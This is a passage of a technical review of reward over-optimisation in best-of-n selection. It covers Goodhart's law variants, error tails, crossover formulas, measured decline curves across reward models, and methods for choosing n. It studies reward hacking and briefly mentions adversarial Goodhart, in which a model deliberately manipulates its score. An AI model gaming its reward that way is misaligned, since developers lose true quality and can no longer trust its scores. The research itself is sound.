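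A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post by Kwa and Thomas, objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to the starting point. Kwa and Thomas replied that they had in mind catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill it had learned, and that an unimproved model may be a bad outcome in itself. In best-of-n, returning to the starting point means that the developer generates thousands of outputs and selects one that is no better, on average, than a single random output.

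Kwa and colleagues also show that limiting KL divergence doesn't solve the problem when scores have heavy tails. Suppose one output in a trillion scores above a million, and these rare outputs score two million on average. Training that raised their frequency to one in 100,000 would increase the model's average score by 20. The KL divergence would be only about 0.00015 nats, because the model would almost always behave as before. Best-of-n can't do this with a moderate n, since it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n.

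Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for text with extreme scores found nothing much higher than 2.2, compared with a typical score of about 0.3, and the probability of Llama writing the highest-scoring text was about e^(−1,340). Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. But 16,000 samples provide little evidence about the top one in a million outputs, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true reward.

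El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation becomes useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it becomes harmful. In these terms, Laplace errors produce the weak law, and the fall in true quality after its peak when errors are heavy-tailed is an example of the strong one.

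### Errors that depend on the output

If the reward model's errors are independent of output quality, strong selection can at worst return true reward to its starting mean. True reward can fall below that mean only if the errors depend on quality, and there are good reasons to expect that they do.

Gao and colleagues give length as a possible example. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns to favour length. Best-of-n then picks answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where extra words don't improve them. This is extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches outputs where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relation can change suddenly.

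Gao and colleagues fitted best-of-n curves that combine a steady gain with a loss that grows faster. They think the loss comes mainly from extremal Goodhart, while regressional Goodhart only makes the steady gain smaller than the gain in score. Their experiments didn't separate the two mechanisms, so this is an interpretation. A heavy-tailed independent error could also produce a decline.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories matter less here. In causal Goodhart, the score relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart. In adversarial Goodhart, the model deliberately manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models incapable of that, and warned that their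 results might not hold for models that can.

Kwa and Thomas agree that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall. They assumed independence to find out whether regressional Goodhart could be severe by itself. One commenter called the assumption implausible, because a proxy usually fails by behaving differently in unfamiliar situations. A smiling face normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of smiling dolls.

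Even normally distributed errors can cause a decline if their spread depends on quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, best-of-n converges to the level of true reward at which the errors have the largest spread. If that spread is largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n ends up choosing them. This happens because the height of a normal curve at a distance s from its mean is about e^(−s²/(2σ²)), where σ is the spread of the error. When s is very large, a small difference in σ changes the height far more than a difference in the means does.

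Simulations with true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 confirmed this. When errors were larger for good outputs, true reward was still at its highest at 512 draws in all six settings. When errors were larger for bad outputs, true reward clearly turned down in four of the six, and the largest drop, 1.94, left it below the average from random choice. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

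Reducing errors only for the best outputs can therefore do harm. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an example in which true reward is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, and all other outputs get exactly the right score. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, a fifth of any gain in score would be a gain in true reward, which would rise without limit. But because the scores in this example never overestimate the best outputs, an extreme score almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, so the average true reward among extreme scorers can't settle above 1.

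### When wrong answers overtake right ones

Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each group, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for right answers and mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w for wrong answers. True reward rises and then falls if right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have more widely spread scores (σ_w > σ_c). The difference in means matters most when there are few draws, but with many draws, wrong answers produce more of the extreme scores because of their wider spread.

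The highest of n normal scores is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The best right and wrong answers therefore score about the same when

μ_c + σ_c √(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log n)

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1.0 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.16) = 3.125 and n* is about 23. Reducing the spread for wrong answers to 1.2 halves the difference in spread, which quadruples the exponent to 12.5 and raises n* to about 270,000.

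Yano and colleagues caution that n* is only a rough estimate of the peak, and the difference between the two can be very large. The table compares n* with the peak calculated directly from the quantile identity, for a model that answers correctly half the time.

| Spread of right and wrong scores | n* | Actual peak | Correct at the peak | Correct at n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.4 | 23 | about 7 draws | 67% | 64% |
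| 1.0 and 1.2 | 270,000 | about 100 draws | 78% | 62% |

The shape of Q predicts the actual peaks much better. In the first case, an answer is most likely to be right at a score of 2.04, which 11% of answers exceed. In the second, that score is 3.27, which 0.7% exceed. Dividing 1 by these shares gives about 9 and 136 draws, which is the right order of magnitude in both cases.

The crossover comes so much later than the peak because over-optimisation begins as soon as an extra draw is slightly more likely to replace a right winner with a wrong one than the reverse. Right answers still win most of the time at that point, and it can take many more draws for wrong answers to catch up. Yano and colleagues use n* in a rule for stopping early, but in the second example a developer who kept drawing until the crossover would make about 2,700 times as many draws as at the peak.

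## How early the decline begins in experiments

In some experiments over-optimisation began with the second draw, while in others the average true reward was still rising at 8,192 draws. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or falls beyond about 64 to 256 draws. Some measured curves level off or start to fall in or near that range, but many don't. The onset depends on the reward model, the model that writes the outputs, the kind of task and how experimenters measure true reward.

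### The curves of 2022

Most later work starts from the measurements of Gao and colleagues. All their models came from the GPT-3 family. A 1.2-billion-parameter model generated responses to a broad range of written instructions, a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers labelled the output with the higher gold score as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained the proxies on 90,000 pairs and kept the rest for testing. They shifted the gold scores so that unselected outputs averaged zero, and rescaled them to a variance of one.

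As n increased, the gold reward rose and later fell. A simple formula fitted the best-of-n curves:

R = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain in gold reward, a sets how fast R rises at first, and b sets how fast the loss grows. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to data they already had.

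The slope of R is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mislabels a/(2b), the position of the peak, as the maximum gold score.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's d and therefore four times its KL divergence.

Suppose the peak comes at 3 nats, which corresponds to about 54 draws. The formula then gives the following curve.

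| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 95% |
| 54 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 84% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 32% |
| 440,000 | 12.0 | 0% |

The top of this curve is very flat. A developer who draws three times as many outputs as the optimum, or a third as many, loses less than 4% of the gain. It takes hundreds of thousands of draws to lose all of it. The flatness also makes it hard to tell where the decline begins.

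The formula describes averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the winner was "A sponge", the correct answer. With 100 draws it was a sentence about a tornado, and with 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole. Across these three answers, the proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and then to 0.95, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34 and then rose to 0.55.

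The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they warn that reward models may share errors. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident definitions, selecting for them doesn't count as a loss, so the measured decline could begin later than the one people would notice.

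### Larger reward models and more labels

Gao and colleagues found that a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the loss grew more slowly, and they reached higher gold scores. The trend was regular enough to predict a reward model's peak gold score from its size.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A reward model that guesses has a loss of 0.693 on test pairs. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

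The size of the model that generates the outputs mattered less for the onset. Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same reward model for both. The larger model's outputs were better before selection and improved less with it, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Results from two sizes in one model family are weak evidence that onset doesn't depend on the model generating the outputs, and later experiments with unrelated models suggest that it does.

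### The same reward models under reinforcement learning

Besides using far more KL divergence than best-of-n, reinforcement learning gave a curve with a different shape:

R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b take different values here. The slope is a − b log d − b, so the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). It falls to zero at d = e^(a/b), where d is e times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the KL divergence at zero gain is only 4 times its value at the peak, so reinforcement learning loses its gain more slowly relative to its own peak. The formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but those versions fitted or extrapolated worse.

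The two methods also differed at equal proxy reward, though by less. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. Best-of-n results are therefore only a rough guide to how much reinforcement learning can be done against a reward model before gold reward declines.

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward during training, hoping to delay over-optimisation. In these experiments the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold reward. It mostly worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

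### What 500 times as many labels bought

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied that question with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to questions from users of a public chatbot-comparison site. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

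This peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten trained reward models, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. On the √(log M) line, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 gives half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the other half takes 290,000 more.

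The growth is slow, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a significance test couldn't distinguish it from √(log M). The test favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, the fits explained less of the variation, around 95% or 96%, but the growth was still slow.

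In this experiment, larger sets of comparisons also covered more prompts. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts, and adding comparisons for the same prompts could have a different effect.

A short argument explains why a logarithm might appear. Suppose the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the developer has information about roughly 2pM relevant answers, and can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of a logarithm. Combined with the limit that KL divergence sets,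 this gives

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the developer allows. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is well below log(1 + 2pM), the developer is selecting too gently to use all the information in the labels. When it is well above, there is no information left to use, and Aouad and colleagues warn that further selection risks over-optimisation. They therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with log M.

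If p is 1%, a value chosen only for illustration, the two terms are equal at 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and at 8.7 nats for 300,000. In best-of-n, these budgets correspond to about 34 and 16,000 draws. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 nats. This is an upper limit, and the budget that Aouad and colleagues prove usable grows only half as fast. Their construction ranks m answers by comparing every pair, which takes about m²/2 comparisons.

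The experiments support this account only in part. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but didn't report a similar test of its location, so the recommended budget rests mainly on the theory. The theory by itself also predicts only a limit on the gain, not a decline. If a reward model scored every answer at its expected gold reward, given the labels, the gain would level off without declining. Any decline must come from real reward models falling short of that ideal, as they do when they overrate unfamiliar answers.

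### When programs and answers can be checked

Gold models are convenient, but they only provide another model's scores. Gui and colleagues instead used tasks where a program can check the answer. They took a public collection with 32 answers per prompt and about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, exam questions across many subjects, short Python programs, and instructions with checkable requirements. Four models had written the answers: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

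For each pair, Gui and colleagues took 32 answers to a prompt and compared the four highest-scoring ones with the full set. In 59 pairs, the top four were right more often than the full set was on average. The six exceptions all involved Python programs.

| Reward model | Pairs of programs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
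| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only one of the 65 pairs, the one with Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. For four of the other reward models, a single random program did better than the program the model picked from any larger sample. The losses were smaller and less certain for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B.

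These reward models barely distinguished working programs from broken ones. The table fits the rule from Yano and colleagues that a second draw helps only if right answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time. The two reward models above 50% gained from a second draw, and the four below it did not. So an ordinary accuracy test would have detected most of these failures without a study of extreme scores.

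Size didn't prevent the decline either. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest proxy that Gao and colleagues tested. They found that larger reward models withstand more selection, but they compared models from one family trained on the same labels, and the finding doesn't carry over to comparisons between families.

The wrong programs that received high scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They more often contained a description of the function, more often had an explanation outside the code, and less often included examples or tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores.

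The same reward model could also be safe to use on one model's programs and harmful on another's. When Eurus-RM-7B scored programs by Llama 3 8B, the four programs it ranked highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points after its peak. When it scored programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points after its peak. The combined result for all four program-writing models depends on how many programs each contributed.

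### An onset that moved with the input format

Thirty-two answers are too few to reveal a late decline, so Gui and colleagues ran a second experiment with 256. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 500 competition problems from the MATH-500 test and 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers. When they were given the question and answer together, as is normal, none showed a clear decline on either test.

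Gui and colleagues then gave the reward models only the answers. With Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 draws instead of 64, then fell by 6.0 points by 256 draws (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). In a further test, they kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted. Accuracy then peaked at 96 draws, and the fall of 0.8 points was too small to distinguish from zero. This result casts doubt on the idea that the early decline occurred because a reward model can't judge an answer without the question.

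Even answers paired with the wrong questions produced no clear decline with Tulu-3, although the peak came at 16 draws. The harmful version also presented the answer as the user's message, where Tulu-3 normally receives the question. Gui and colleagues think this format change may be an important part of the explanation. The answers and the reward model were the same throughout, yet the onset of the decline moved by a factor of 16. A developer who measures the onset with one input format can't rely on that measurement after changing the format.

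### Problems that get worse while the average improves

Yano and colleagues went well beyond 256 draws, using a collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and an answering model, in mathematics and programming. They scored the answers with reward models that ranked near the top of a recent benchmark, and reported accuracy separately for the cases in which reward hacking occurred.

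| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacked cases, highest value | Hacked cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 16.3% at n = 256 | 3.7% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 26.1% at n = 512 | 17.9% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 16.2% at n = 256 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% at n = 32 | 5.7% |

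Average accuracy over all cases was still rising at 8,192 draws for all four reward models. Selection was making results much worse on some problems, but gains on the others more than made up for those losses. A developer looking only at the average would see no reason to stop adding draws.

The steep falls in the last column need some caution. The subset contains cases that Yano and colleagues identified as hacked, so a decline there is expected. At 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, more than half of the simulated selections include the highest-scoring answer in the pool, so accuracy at this n depends on very few answers per problem. The timing of the decline is more informative than its depth. With the three Skywork models, it began only after several hundred draws.

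More problems might decline at larger n. In 71% of cases, right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers had more widely spread scores. If scores are normally distributed, this combination eventually makes best-of-n performance decline. Yet average performance kept improving up to 8,192 draws, possibly because the decline can start extremely late when the two spreads are close.

Experiments with a simulated robot show a similar split between the average and single tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short movements at a time. A simulator, used in place of a learned reward model, scored each proposal for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. They deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator, such as random noise in the predicted positions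 of objects.

Over 60 tasks, the share of runs that finished safely rose from 43.8% without selection to 47.0% with 75 proposals. An accurate scoring simulator would have raised it to 49.8%, so scoring errors removed about half of the possible gain but did not cause an overall decline. However, when the task was to hand over a soda and the positions were noisy, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. Each figure comes from ten runs, so successes fell from five to one. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed a strong effect.

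### Why some curves fall and others don't

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true reward doesn't have to rise and then fall when the reward model is imperfect. It is still puzzling that Gao and colleagues saw this pattern so regularly while Gui and colleagues saw it clearly in only one of 65 pairs. Part of the explanation is that Gui and colleagues used fewer draws, and best-of-32 reaches only 2.5 nats. If true reward peaks at 3 nats, it would still be rising at that point, so a pool of 32 answers would not reveal the decline.

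Even 256 draws may be too few to reveal a decline. On the curve that peaks at 54 draws, best-of-256 has lost only about 5% of the peak gain, which would be half a point if selection had raised accuracy by 10 points at the peak. Gui and colleagues measured the same half-point fall with Tulu-3 on MATH-500 in the normal format, with an interval from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.2. Their results therefore rule out a steep decline in the settings they tested, but not a gentle one like the one Gao and colleagues found.

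The other part of the explanation is that the two measures count different things as a loss. A gold model's score can fall because of a slightly worse tone, needless length or a vaguer explanation, while a checking program only tests whether the answer is right. If selection replaces a short correct solution with a padded correct one, the gold reward may fall while accuracy stays the same. Selection can't change accuracy on problems where the candidate answers are all right or all wrong. Checkable tasks measure correctness more reliably, but they provide little evidence of how soon selection starts to make a letter or a piece of advice worse.

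Accuracy can fall sharply even on tasks with checkable answers. Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model from 2023. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Most of the selected outputs probably contained no usable answer, because many of these puzzles are multiple-choice and guessing would score higher than 1.7%.

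OASST's age doesn't fully explain the decline, because Yu and colleagues also saw accuracy on GSM8K rise and then fall with a newer Skywork reward model of about a billion parameters. Gui and colleagues used the same reward model on the same test with answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy peaked at 12 draws and had fallen only 0.7 points by 256, which they couldn't distinguish from no change. Yu and colleagues drew twice as many answers, but their answers also came from a different model, and the Eurus-RM-7B results show that this can make a large difference. The point at which a published study finds a decline is therefore weak evidence of when it would begin for the same reward model with answers from another model.

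## Methods for setting the selection pressure

The n at which over-optimisation begins varies too much between settings for a developer to rely on a published value. The most reliable approach is to collect some true-reward labels and find the n at which quality peaks. Because labels are expensive, several methods instead use only the scores, or how unusual an output is. Other methods keep n fixed and change either the scores or how strongly selection favours the highest ones.

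### Finding the peak with labels

HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, starts with outputs that have both a proxy reward and a true reward. The true rewards can come from a language model acting as a judge, or from a stronger reward model that costs too much to run on every output. The developer needs to collect the true rewards only once.

HedgeTune converts the proxy rewards into quantiles, which gives an estimate of Q(u), the mean true reward at quantile u. It then treats n as a continuous number and solves

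∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

The left-hand side is the slope of V(n), the average true reward of best-of-n, so the solution is the point where extra draws stop helping. HedgeTune rounds this solution to a whole number. In the earlier example where the top 1% of outputs are nonsense, the solution is 9.49, which lies between the two best whole numbers, 9 and 10.

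The same procedure can set the inverse temperature λ in soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n outputs at random, favouring those with high scores. At the best λ, score and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. If the correlation were positive, a larger λ would raise the average true reward, and if it were negative, a smaller λ would.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt, with a proxy reward that was accurate except at the top, where they reversed its relation to the true reward. With only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then trained small reward models on labels from a larger gold model. Where the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and stayed there. Where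 the proxy reward conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best λ was zero, which means picking at random.

HedgeTune finds a point where the slope of V(n) is zero, but this is the best n only if V(n) has a single peak. If Q changes direction several times, there can be several such points, and if V(n) first falls and then rises, HedgeTune finds the worst n. A developer can check for this without labelling more outputs, because the same labelled outputs give an estimate of V(n) for every n up to the number of outputs per prompt.

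### A cap tested on separate data

Another risk is choosing an n that looks best on the labelled sample only by chance. Gui and colleagues guard against this by splitting each task's data into two halves. On one half, they compare the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with the average answer. If the top four are right at least as often, they keep n = 32. Otherwise they choose whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gives the highest accuracy. They measure the effect of the chosen n on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

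In the six pairs of a task and a reward model whose top four answers were worse than average, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Their accuracy had fallen by an average of 9.3 points between the best n and n = 32, so the cap recovered nearly all of the loss. However, in four of the six pairs the best n was 1, so the right cap turns selection off.

Over all 65 pairs, the average gain was only 0.85 points. The six bad pairs account for almost all of it, since 9.2 × 6/65 ≈ 0.85. In the other 59, best-of-32 did little or no harm, so a cap could bring little or no improvement.

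Gui and colleagues also tried soft best-of-n on the same answers, choosing λ on one half of the data. They applied it to quantiles instead of raw scores so that one outlying score couldn't dominate the choice. It gained 9.2 points on the six bad pairs and 0.68 over all 65, which implies an average loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59. The overall difference between soft best-of-n and the cap was too small to distinguish from zero. The cap takes less compute, because a cap of 2 requires only two outputs per prompt while soft best-of-n requires all 32.

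Comparing the top four answers with the average wasn't clearly better at predicting where a cap would help than an ordinary accuracy test, which measures the share of pairs of answers that the reward model ranked correctly. The comparison scored 0.98 and the accuracy test scored 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves, so there is little evidence to show which predictor is better.

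### Why no pool of outputs certifies a larger n

A test with 32 answers per prompt can justify an n of up to 32, but Gui and colleagues prove that it can't rule out a decline at larger n. For any measured curve and any margin of error, they construct another curve that stays within that margin up to the number of answers tested per prompt, but loses all the benefit of selection at larger n.

The construction confines the fault to a fraction of top-scoring outputs too small to matter within the pool, as with the earlier reward model that was wrong only about the top one in 10,000. Testing more prompts makes the curve more precise up to the size of the pool but doesn't extend it. A developer who wants a larger n needs more outputs per prompt or an assumption about the highest scores. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve.

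### Stopping without labels

The stopping rule by Yano and colleagues relies on such an assumption and uses only the scores. As outputs for a prompt arrive, the program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores. It treats the component with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower component has the wider spread, the program calculates the crossover n*, the number of outputs at which the highest-scoring wrong answer is expected to match the highest-scoring right one. It stops once it has drawn at least n* outputs, but never before 32, because the approximation behind n* is poor for small samples. It then returns the highest-scoring output.

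The table shows results for a budget of 8,192 draws. "Hacked" cases are those in which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with stopping | Hacked cases, no stopping | Hacked cases, with stopping | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
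| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule reduces the number of draws by between a fifth and a third with almost no effect on overall accuracy. It is much less successful at preventing over-optimisation. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy in the hacked cases peaked at 16.3% but was down to 7.9% when the rule stopped. One likely reason is that n* can come long after the peak, so the rule often stops too late.

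The rule can also treat wrong answers as right ones. Wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. In most of these they also had the wider spread, so the rule never stops and best-of-n keeps getting worse. In 1.4% of all cases, wrong answers scored higher on average but right answers had the wider spread. More draws would eventually help in these cases, but the rule may stop too early. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 reduces this group to 0.4%, but also reduces the share of cases where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

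More fundamentally, the two components may not correspond to right and wrong answers. If a reward model scores long answers higher than short ones, the fit may separate answers by length. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that the rule needs further study where the scores don't form two groups.

### Giving less weight to the highest scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a method that keeps selection pressure from growing without limit as n increases. The reason for wanting a limit is a general inequality. Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, and let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original model's outputs. Then

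average size of the error among selected outputs ≤ ε × √(average of w² over the original outputs)

For best-of-n, the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the error among selected outputs is at most 0.14 with 16 draws. With 1,000 draws the limit is 1.12, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 on this scale.

The χ² divergence is the average of w², minus 1. Huang and colleagues maximise the average proxy reward minus a penalty on this divergence, rather than the usual KL divergence. The solution gives no weight to outputs that score below a cut-off, and above it the weight increases linearly with the score. With a cut-off at zero, an output that scores 10 gets twice the weight of one that scores 5. Exponential reweighting with λ = 1 would give the first output 148 times the weight of the second.

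The program approximates this distribution by rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with a probability that depends on its weight. Extra draws make the approximation more accurate but don't change the target distribution. Huang and colleagues call the method InferenceTimePessimism because it discounts high scores on rare outputs. They tested it on GSM8K with the OASST reward model and several models generating the answers. As n grew, accuracy with best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy with InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall.

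The developer still has to choose how strong the penalty is, and if it is too strong, the method gains little from a good reward model. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative in practice because it penalises every departure from the original distribution equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid this by choosing between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and estimate how tightly outputs crowd near the top. In their model, the share of outputs within x of the maximum is x^(1/κ). With κ = 0.2, only one output in 100,000 lies within 0.1 of the maximum, and with κ = 5, 63% do. They estimate κ from the scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. When κ is small, the method selects almost as aggressively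 as exponential reweighting, and when κ is large it moves towards linear weights. (They call a large κ a heavy tail, although the term usually means that a few scores lie far above the rest.)

Hsu and colleagues report that Best-of-Tails gets better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Estimating κ requires no labels, but the distribution of scores isn't enough to tell which outputs are good. Two reward models could produce identical distributions even if one gave its highest scores to right answers and the other to wrong ones. In the data used by Gui and colleagues, a label-free measure of the spread of the highest scores was worse than guessing at predicting where a cap would help, scoring 0.36 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This isn't a direct test of Best-of-Tails, because Best-of-Tails uses a different measure and Gui and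 colleagues couldn't run it on their data.

### Is best-of-n suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best choice of n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. Adam Block co-wrote both papers.

Huang and colleagues measure quality by the average true reward and the reward model's accuracy by its mean-squared error, ε². They compare each method with a better distribution of outputs that the developer would like to match. The difficulty of matching this distribution depends on its coverage, C, which is how many times more likely an output is under it than under the original model, averaged over the better distribution's own outputs. If the better distribution keeps only the best 1% of the model's outputs, C is 100.

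They prove that no selection method can guarantee an average true reward closer to this target than ¼ε√C, for any C of at least 16. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this distance is 0.125. If no single output has a very large factor, best-of-n with a well-chosen n can match the limit to within a constant multiple. If only the average factor is limited, best-of-n can do worse, while the pessimistic method still matches the limit.

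Sriraman and Block object that mean-squared error is a strange measure for best-of-n. Doubling every score changes the error but not which output wins. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons, so the true reward may have no meaningful numerical scale. They therefore measure quality by the win rate against the original model, and accuracy by the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that the reward model ranks wrongly, with ties counting half. Calling this share e, they prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most about

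n × e × log(1/e) + E, with E calculated at M = n / log(1/e)

The first term measures the harm from over-optimisation and grows with n. The second, E, is the part of the target distribution's probability that exceeds M times the original model's probability, and it shrinks as n grows. If the target is the best 1% of outputs, E is 0.5 at M = 50 and zero at M = 100. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower limit for every method, and best-of-n with the right n matches it except for a logarithmic factor. In some cases, the pessimistic method does arbitrarily worse on win rate than a simpler alternative they propose.

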